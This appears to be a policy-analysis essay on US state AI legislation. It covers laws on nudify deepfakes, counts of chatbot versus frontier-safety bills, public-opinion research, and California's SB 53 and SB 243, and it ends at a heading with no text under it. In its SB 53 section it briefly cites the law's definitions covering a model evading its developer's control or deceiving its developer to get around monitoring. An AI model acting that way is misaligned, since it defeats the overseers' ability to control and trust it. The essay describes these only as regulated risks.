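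David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney, sued some of the largest nudify websites in August 2024. He then sponsored the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) because existing law did not reach the companies that kept such sites running. Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. It extends liability in two stages.

The first stage applies to the operator of a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a website or app whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes. The law treats the operator as having created and disclosed the images, and presumes that the operator knew the people in them had not consented. To rebut this presumption, the operator must produce those people's express written consent. A notice telling users not to upload photos without permission is not a defense.

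The law also applies to the operator's suppliers, which could include a payment processor or a web host. A victim or public prosecutor can send a supplier evidence that it is helping to keep such a service running. If the supplier hasn't stopped within 30 days, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the violations. Victims can recover up to $50,000 in statutory damages, or $250,000 if there was malice. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice, without proving that anyone suffered actual harm.

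TechNet objected to the rule on suppliers, the bill's central enforcement mechanism. It won some changes, including language limiting the rule to companies that still provide a service they could end. By July 2026, the pressure had moved from the people making the images to Apple and Google. That month, Chiu's office sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

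AB 621 is a small step towards duties on model developers. A developer that sells access to its model to a nudify app might well count as a supplier, but one that has released a model for anyone to download probably would not, since it has no continuing service to withdraw. Grok falls outside the definition of a deepfake pornography service because it has many other uses. A victim could not rely on AB 621's presumptions against xAI and would have to show that the company itself broke the law, for example by recklessly aiding a user.

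Minnesota's law goes further because it has no such test of purpose. It covers websites and software that can nudify an identifiable person, with penalties of up to $500,000, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. A company with a general-purpose image model therefore has to build in safeguards before anyone complains. The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon make a similar demand through consumer-protection law. Bans in Britain and the European Union also target nudification tools.

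This brings deepfake law closer to SB 1047, which would also have made developers guard against what users might do with their models. But nudified photos are easy to recognize, so a developer can test for them in an afternoon. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists, who may disagree about the result. Penalties after the fact can also work reasonably well for deepfakes, because victims survive to sue and companies learn from each case. They work poorly for mass-casualty attacks, which is why frontier safety laws concentrate on what a developer does beforehand.

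### Objections about speech and over-removal

The 48-hour duty gives platforms a reason to remove too much. They risk a penalty for wrongly leaving an image up, but they are immune for wrongly removing one if they acted in good faith and the circumstances made its publication appear unlawful. The Act doesn't penalize false requests or provide a procedure for the person who posted the image to contest its removal. The removal duty also lacks the criminal offense's exception for matters of public concern. A politician could try to use the process against an authentic, newsworthy photo, and a cautious platform might comply.

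The Act's defenders can point out that a request must include a signature and contact details, which should deter some abuse. Platforms also keep some discretion. Ferguson asked them to explain any decision not to remove an image, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), so the FTC evidently expects them to refuse some requests. Slower removal can also do serious harm, since an intimate image can spread to a victim's school or workplace within hours. These points justify a short deadline, but they don't explain why Congress left out a way to appeal, which it could have added without delaying the first removal.

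The objection to Minnesota's ban is stronger because the ban covers making an image as well as publishing it. xAI sued in July 2026, calling the law "overbroad" and a restriction on tools of visual expression. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees, although he thinks nudify apps deserve to be shunned. He compares the ban with the state's earlier law against sharing real intimate images, which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld in 2020. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law restricting speech to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The earlier law met that standard because it covered only intentional sharing without consent and had seven exemptions, for purposes such as medical treatment and scientific research. The new law's definition of a nudified image depends on whether a reasonable person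 would believe the body shown is real.

Minnesota replies that the law is narrowly tailored to nonconsensual sexual images, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day. If Masnick is right, legislators could probably save most of the ban by adding consent, intent and a list of exemptions.

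### What the federal law leaves out

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress can pass a law on AI almost unanimously when the harm is concrete. But the Act mentions artificial intelligence only in its definition of a digital forgery, next to "any other computer-generated or technological means", so a fake made by hand in Photoshop counts equally. It doesn't require anyone to test a model, report an incident or assess a catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply fully and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

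The Act is also poor evidence of displacement. The Senate spent so little time on the bill that it held no recorded vote, and Trump had rescinded Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers before the bill passed either chamber. Members of Congress could vote for it without taking any position on frontier safety, so their votes are little guide to whether they would support a frontier bill.

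## Do the bill counts show a shift or an addition?

The number of chatbot bills in state legislatures grew roughly tenfold between 2025 and 2026. Frontier safety bills remained few, but their number did not fall. This fits an addition better than a shift, although the counts are rough and cannot show how many frontier bills legislators would have written if they had not taken up chatbots.

### Bills and laws from 2024 to 2026

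The total number of AI bills increased each year. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists under 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states for 2026 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills from 2025 that could affect companies. It classed 3.8% under chatbots and 2.9% under frontier or foundation models. These are probably shares of category labels, with some bills carrying more than one, because the smallest category is 0.4%, which is less than one bill in 210. The percentages fit a total of 239 labels, which would mean nearly equal numbers of chatbot bills (nine) and frontier or foundation model bills (seven).

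By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, which had also published the 2025 study, was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. There is no equally careful count of frontier bills for 2026, but Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* cites eight by number and lists six states that were considering them: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Gluck and her colleagues had listed five states in 2025, but two of those, California and New York, went on to pass their bills. The number of states without a frontier law that were known to be considering one therefore rose from three to six.

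The best source on enacted laws is *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy center at New York University. He counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots or similar products by 1 July 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot bills introduced | No count | About 9 | 98 by March, over 100 by July |
| Chatbot laws enacted | 0 | 5 | 14 by 1 July |
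| States named as considering frontier bills | California, at least | 5 | 6 |
| Frontier safety laws | 0 | 2 (California, New York) | Illinois bill passed by legislators, not yet law on 1 July |

Connecticut also enacted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers in 2026, but no duty to assess risks or report incidents.

Chatbots were the largest category of state AI bills in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm*. Still, the 98 chatbot bills were only 6.5% of the 1,500 total. That share probably understates their importance, because many of the 1,500 would do little more than fund a program or set up a task force. Gluck and her colleagues considered 210 of the 2025 bills relevant to companies, about a fifth of the 1,033 AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted that year. If the same share of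 the 2026 bills were relevant, that would be about 300, and chatbots would account for almost a third of them. According to Brennen's figures, 14 of the 109 enacted laws, or 13%, were about chatbots.

Laws against personal harms outnumbered frontier laws before the wave of chatbot legislation. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) found 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that dealt with AI in some way. Of these, 82 concerned deepfakes, including 26 on child sexual abuse material and 29 on sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. No state had a frontier safety law until 2025. Child safety therefore did not overtake catastrophic risk in state law, though catastrophic risk may have led the political debate in 2023.

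### Why the trackers disagree

Early in 2026, JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* reported 78 chatbot bills in 27 states, while Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 in 30 states. The later total of 98 is higher partly because legislators were still introducing bills. The sources also define chatbot legislation differently, which explains much of the rest. Brennen counts two companion chatbot laws for 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum counts five chatbot laws, and Hayden finds ten chatbot laws for 2023 to 2025, including limits on AI in therapy. For 2026, Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) finds new chatbot laws in only seven states because it covers laws that affect health care.

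Even the Future of Privacy Forum's two counts of five chatbot laws seem to cover different laws. *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental*, by Gluck, Do and Rice, also counts bills as "enacted" if they had passed both chambers and were awaiting a governor's signature. One of its five chatbot bills was California's AB 1064, which Newsom then vetoed. The forum's 2026 list has a New Hampshire law instead.

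The frontier total for 2025 is just as uncertain. Besides the seven labels for frontier models, Gluck and colleagues assigned about 13 for "AI safety", a category for bills on safety testing, published safety protocols and whistleblowers, which frontier safety laws also cover. If enough of those bills dealt with catastrophic risk, the true frontier count for 2025 could be well above seven, and the apparent stability in 2026 might actually be a fall.

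Bills that cover both subjects also complicate the count, because they can be placed in either category. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan treat bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as frontier bills with added protections for children. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list kept by a consumer advocacy group, includes the same four as child-safety bills. Excluding them leaves three states without a frontier law that considered a frontier bill in 2026, the same number as in 2025. Those states are Massachusetts, Michigan and Illinois, which had other frontier bills.

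No single tracker fully covers both agendas. Gluck and her colleagues left out changes to criminal law, and therefore most laws against sexual deepfakes. The National Conference of State Legislatures has a category for child sexual abuse material, which accounts for 3% of the 2025 bills it tracked, but none for chatbots or frontier models.

The number of bills introduced also exaggerates how much lawmaking took place. Public Citizen's list has about 80 entries, and nearly half had failed by 20 May 2026, including 13 in Florida, Missouri and Oklahoma. Some entries are versions of the same proposal. In Hawaii, a House bill and its Senate counterpart went into another Senate bill, which had its own House counterpart, so one effort produced four bill numbers. Public Citizen also offers legislators a model bill, which makes it easy to introduce more bills.

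States have less reason to copy a frontier law than a chatbot law. Only a few companies train models above the usual threshold, and once California makes them publish a safety plan, people in every other state can read it. A tenth state that passed the same law would add little. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law, on the condition that legislators amend it to nearly match California's. According to Engine, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as part of a process in which a few large states set a national standard. Chatbot laws have more local effects, since a company can check ages or limit features in one state and not in another. Chatbot laws would therefore likely outnumber frontier laws even if legislators cared equally about both.

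A count also gives a weak law the same weight as a strong one. In 2026 Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, according to Engine, and in the same session passed a law that only ordered a study of chatbot regulation. Frontier laws vary less, but the California and New York bills of 2025 dropped two requirements of SB 1047, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The Illinois bill would require audits again starting in 2028. So the strongest frontier duties weakened when there were about nine chatbot bills in the country and strengthened when there were about a hundred, the opposite of what we would expect if chatbot bills were displacing frontier bills. Three bills are too few to prove much, though, and the veto of SB 1047 is enough to explain why its successors were milder.

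### What declined in 2026

States introduced more AI bills in 2026 but enacted fewer laws. Brennen counted 109 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Fourteen of the 2026 laws were about chatbots, leaving 95 on other AI subjects. States passed only five chatbot laws in all of 2025, so at least 116 of the 121 laws passed by that July were on other subjects. The number of laws on other AI subjects therefore fell by at least 18%.

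This is the best evidence in the counts that another kind of AI lawmaking declined while chatbot law grew. But the clearest decline was in broad regulation of AI in decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters. Brennen describes a near total collapse of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a much weaker one before the original took effect. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* attributes much of the move from sweeping bills to narrower ones to concern about children online. That may be true of 2026, but Gluck and her colleagues had already seen legislators retreating from broad frameworks in 2025, when chatbot bills were still rare. Industry opposition and a lawsuit against Colorado's law are more direct explanations.

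Federal pressure may also help explain the turn to chatbot laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws but told officials not to seek to preempt those on child safety. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* says this pressure discouraged other AI bills and left room for chatbot laws. The number of states that had enacted any AI law by July fell from 39 to 29, which is consistent with that view. Brennen is more cautious. He found that 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control, and he found no simple relationship between enactment and how much federal broadband money a state stood to lose. He also expected child safety to attract attention with or without the order.

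If federal pressure discouraged frontier bills in 2026, the counts would look much the same as if chatbot bills had displaced them. In both cases, chatbot laws would grow in number and frontier laws would remain rare, so bill counts alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

Limited floor time is a weaker explanation than it may seem. State legislators introduce nearly 250,000 bills a year, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), so 98 chatbot bills are about 0.04% of the total. A frontier bill that runs out of floor time has also lost time to bills on roads, taxes and schools. Competition is more plausible inside a technology committee, where a few members and their staff handle most AI bills. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen" in state capitols, but they also report that legislators have increased their scrutiny of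 frontier models.

### Studies of reports and hearings

Bills are only one sign of what policymakers pay attention to. Since 2023, many states have set up committees to study AI, and their reports show what policymakers discuss before they write a bill. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared all 18 published reports with a catalog of AI risks drawn from research. The state reports gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks. They tended to treat risks briefly and in general terms, and the risks they raised only partly matched those in the research. These findings do not show how the committees ranked catastrophe against harm to children, or whether attention moved over time, since the study did not compare earlier reports with later ones.

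*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the six Senate Judiciary hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Three hearings were about rules and legislation for AI in general, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. None had children as its stated theme, although senators and witnesses raised the subject. The study ends before Garcia and Raine testified in September 2025, so it provides a baseline but does not measure change. A better test would compare the time spent on child safety and on catastrophic risk in AI hearings from 2023 to 2026. If time on catastrophic risk fell as time on child safety rose, that would be evidence of a shift that bill counts could miss.

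### Which accounts the counts rule out

Chatbot bills did not replace frontier bills. At least as many states without a frontier law were considering one in 2026 as in 2025, and legislators passed a third such law. The chatbot bills may still have displaced some frontier legislation, since states might otherwise have passed more frontier laws, or stronger ones.

The figures fit an addition better than a shift. In 2025 the only two states that enacted companion chatbot laws by Brennen's definition, California and New York, were also the only two that enacted frontier safety laws. This overlap would be surprising if each subject crowded out the other. But both are large, Democratic-run states that legislate heavily on technology, so the overlap may only show that active legislatures pass more laws on every subject. Nebraska looks more like a case of displacement, since in 2026 it enacted a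 chatbot law while its bill with frontier duties failed. In Utah, however, the bill with frontier duties and a separate chatbot bill both failed.

Democrats introduced 75% of the 210 AI bills that Gluck and her colleagues tracked in 2025, but only 53% of the 98 chatbot bills in 2026. Republicans introduced 25% and 46%, respectively. Many sponsors of chatbot bills were therefore probably new to regulating AI companies, which is some evidence against the idea that the same people kept regulating these companies and simply changed their justification. Some legislators may still have done so, since party totals don't show who sponsored which bills before.

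Testing the combination account requires the histories of individual bills, because a tracker that files a combined bill under one subject can't show whether the child-safety provisions helped the frontier-AI duties pass or whether negotiators removed those duties.

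## Do people act on harm to children more readily than on extinction risk?

People probably do act more readily on harm to children than on extinction risk, but the evidence is thin. In an American test from October 2025, people preferred messages about children to messages about extinction as reasons to take action. But they were only choosing between slogans, and messages about jobs did better than both. So public feeling can't fully explain why chatbots, rather than layoffs, became the largest category of state AI bills in 2026.

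Concern about an issue, willingness to act on it and voting on it are also different things. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and never write to a senator about it, and a parent who signs a petition about chatbots may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

### What the message tests measured

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything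 as important.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores of any theme, so their success depended little on wording. Even people without children ranked the theme second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that it was lowest "across all demographics".

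The focus groups help explain why jobs have not dominated AI politics. Participants cared a great deal about work, but they rarely connected the threat to their jobs with political action and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. When they discussed children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. People don't expect children to protect themselves in the same way, so a parent's worry leads more naturally to a demand that companies or the government act.

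Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and they appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This result matters more for frontier safety law than the paper suggests, because SB 1047 also covered such weapons. The test shows that talk of extinction mobilizes people poorly, but a campaign for the same frontier bill could talk about weapons instead.

A forced choice only ranks messages against each other, so one theme must come last even if all six move people. Nobody in the test had to sign anything, and the test had no control group that saw no messages.

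The researchers have a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI risk, and their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper recommends the kind of campaign that such organizations could run. But they write as people who were moved to act by warnings of extinction, so the result went against their own instincts. An independent replication would be a better test of the result than guessing at their motives.

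The paper's best evidence of behavior is Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025 as the press covered Raine's death. This fits the theory of focusing events, but a search takes only seconds, and the paper acknowledges that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

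Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action in a preregistered trial dated March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. According to a second-hand summary, environmental harm scored 100 on the index of willingness, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation.

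The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores each harm relative to the one that most moved people to act. Extinction's 14 is not the percentage of people willing to act. If zero means no effect, extinction moved people about a seventh as much as environmental harm did. Otherwise, the ratio means little, though the ranking would still hold.

The trial also can't show whether people act more readily on harm to children than on extinction risk, because "relationship harms" include adults withdrawing from friends or falling in love with a chatbot. Child safety reportedly came up more often in participants' own comments during the week when the Grok scandal was at its height. That suggests a measurement taken at one time may miss how quickly news changes what people want to act on.

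In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where charitable projects seek donors, Social Change Lab promised strategies that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It planned to test eight conditions and measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. Preregistration limits how far a group can adjust its analysis to suit its supporters, but the group can still write a vivid message for one harm and a dull one for another.

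The environmental result has some independent support. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation. The study measured opinions about policy and did not compare these messages with ones about children or extinction.

The British trial reportedly also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but research on real petitions suggests some caution. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* examined nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. Posts expressing outrage spread further, which brought in signatures. But among petitions that had spread equally far, those with more outrage had fewer signatures. Anger about a dead teenager may therefore spread the story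 to more people without making each of them more likely to act.

### Does one worry drive out another?

The displacement account is correct only if concern about children reduces concern about catastrophe, or at least uses up time and energy that people would otherwise have given to it. A preference for one message over another does not by itself show that this happens.

According to a psychological theory called the finite pool of worry, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one danger starts to worry them more, others worry them less. Elke Weber applied the theory to climate change in 2006, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. If the theory is right, a mother who reads about Raine's death should become less worried about AI-aided weapons, even though she has learned nothing reassuring about them.

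Some evidence on climate change supports the theory. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the recession was the main reason public concern about climate change fell after 2008. But evidence from the pandemic, a harder test, mostly went against the theory. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that COVID-19 had reduced their concern about the climate. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and others reported that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but that worry did not follow this pattern, and people who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other.

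A legislative committee may have time for only one danger even when voters worry about both. Child safety could therefore displace catastrophic risk on the committee's agenda without any voter becoming less worried about catastrophe.

In AI, the argument over distraction began with the concern that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial raised this concern and urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs risk, disputes that view.

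Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks draws people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

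Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the third experiment did not clearly confirm this.

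One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. The studies tested 69 preregistered hypotheses, so one result like this is not surprising.

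These experiments are evidence against a strict version of the finite pool, in which any new worry about AI must push out an old one. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that welcomes the findings, argues that people should generally assume that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false. That goes too far here, because Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction stories reduce concern about immediate harms, not whether concern about child safety reduces concern about extinction.

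The effect need not be the same in both directions. A story about a named boy is easier to remember than a warning about future models, and may well hold attention longer. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could help answer this, since one group read only about immediate risks but also rated existential ones. Their data are public, so another researcher could compare that group with the control group. The test would be imperfect, because the immediate risks they studied were mainly problems such as bias, misinformation and job loss. A better experiment would be to show people coverage of suicides linked to chatbots, wait a few weeks, and then ask them to divide a donation or a call to a legislator between child safety and extinction risk.

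### What the polls asked

Polls show widespread concern about both harm to children and extinction risk, but their questions on the two are rarely comparable. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) provides an earlier baseline from a question that did not mention AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report the main results of the Seismic and Reuters/Ipsos polls below, but not the full questions.

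| Poll | Who ran or paid for it | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 | Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit think tank | Name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | AI 9%, climate change 58%, nuclear and similar weapons 42% |
| US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, June 2025 | Seismic Foundation | Concern about what AI will do to relationships and jobs | Relationships 60%, jobs 57% |
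| The same five countries, parents only | Seismic Foundation | Concern about one's child forming a romantic relationship with an AI | 69% |
| US, August 2025 | Reuters, with Ipsos | Fear that people may replace human relationships with AI companions | About two thirds |
| US, 2025 | Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favor |

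The Gallup result is popular with supporters of both agendas, and either could be right, because "AI safety" might make one person think of a chatbot encouraging self-harm and another think of a cyberattack.

When surveys ask about losing control of AI, concern can look as high as it does for relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues put it at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's. But a figure of 36% has also been reported for the Seismic survey, so the comparison is unreliable. If the higher figure is right, extinction may have done poorly in the message test because people see nothing they can do about it, not because they are unconcerned.

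Believing that AI is dangerous is also different from worrying about it day to day. In a 2023 American survey by Rethink Priorities, quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Seismic found that people who were not prompted ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A legislator who reads only prompted polls will overestimate how many voters are waiting for an AI law of any kind.

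### Votes, and laws that pass without them

The evidence on voting is weaker still. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a philanthropically funded study based on a survey of 2,911 British adults, finds that voters leaving the Labour Party are the most worried about AI. Those who have given up on the political system tend towards Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, while those who still think someone could fix it tend towards the Greens. But the study doesn't show that they left because of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as one of a wider set of grievances. If so, the same discontent could make them both worry about AI and change their vote. In the United States, the exit poll of November 2026 is closer to direct evidence, though it followed a summer of AI incidents.

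Trippenbach and colleagues argue that strong AI policy requires a public movement built on everyday harms. They hope that demands for testing, audits and liability after the chatbot suicides will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, but they concede that the effort could go no further than age limits for chatbots. Their claim that such a movement is necessary is hard to reconcile with California's frontier law, which Newsom signed in 2025 although the public had shown almost no interest in AI extinction.

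Legislators may also respond to arguments that don't persuade most voters. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the group reported by May 2026 that 125 of them, from several parties, had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Signing a statement is easy for a politician, and the count comes from ControlAI itself. But a briefing, unlike a one-line message about extinction, gives legislators time to ask questions and a specific rule to support.

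## What did California do when it signed both kinds of law in 2025?

California enacted a frontier safety law and a companion chatbot law in the same session, and there is little sign that either helped or hurt the other. The state Senate gave final approval to SB 243, the chatbot law, on 11 September 2025 and to SB 53, the frontier law, two days later. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September and SB 243 on 13 October. The same day, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter chatbot bill that had been SB 243's open rival that autumn.

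### What SB 53 requires of frontier developers

SB 53 was the first frontier safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

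The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Because the harm must come from one incident, a chatbot's contribution to a hundred separate suicides would not meet this definition.

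SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) from theft. The company sets the thresholds itself. It breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but a vague framework is hard to violate. The company can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

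Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. This matters because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

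Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition leaves out many near misses. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without an injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, but the office will publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. Officials will therefore learn of warning signs that the public may never hear about in detail, which makes a small incident less likely to create demand for stronger law.

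The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who happens to notice a problem may not qualify. If a protected employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

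Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold.

### What SB 53 dropped from the vetoed bill

SB 53 does not include SB 1047's requirements that developers secure a model before training it, be able to shut it down fully, and undergo yearly outside audits. A large developer must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but it could in principle disclose that no outsiders were involved.

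A version of SB 53 from earlier in the session, summarized in LegiPlex's *Senate Bill 53*, required annual audits by independent third parties. Their removal is the kind of weakening that displacement predicts, but a more direct explanation is that Senator Wiener had just lost one bill to Newsom's veto and had good reason to write the next one to the governor's specifications. After the 2024 veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics how the state should approach frontier AI. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes their report as strongly focused on transparency and reporting, and suggests that it gave Wiener the go-ahead to rewrite SB 53 in July 2025. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanks the governor for helping to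 refine the bill.

SB 53 does little to address Newsom's 2024 complaint about regulating only the largest models, since it keeps SB 1047's computing-power threshold and adds a revenue test for most duties. Its closest response is to have the state's Department of Technology review its definitions every year. Either the academics changed Newsom's mind or he had objected to the burden of SB 1047's duties more than his veto message implied.

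### What SB 243 requires of companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity, or technical assistance. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, since many people use it for more than work.

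Some of the duties protect users of every age. An operator must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. The operator may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users in distress to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol and warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

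Other duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A company that never asks users their age can avoid many of these duties. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) reported that SB 243 requires age verification, but the law's text does not. That requirement comes from AB 1043, a separate law on app stores and operating systems that Newsom signed in the same package.

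From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, a right SB 53 does not give the public.

New York had passed similar rules on disclosure and suicide earlier in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, SB 243 was the first law to add protections specifically for young people.

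### Why child-safety groups turned against SB 243

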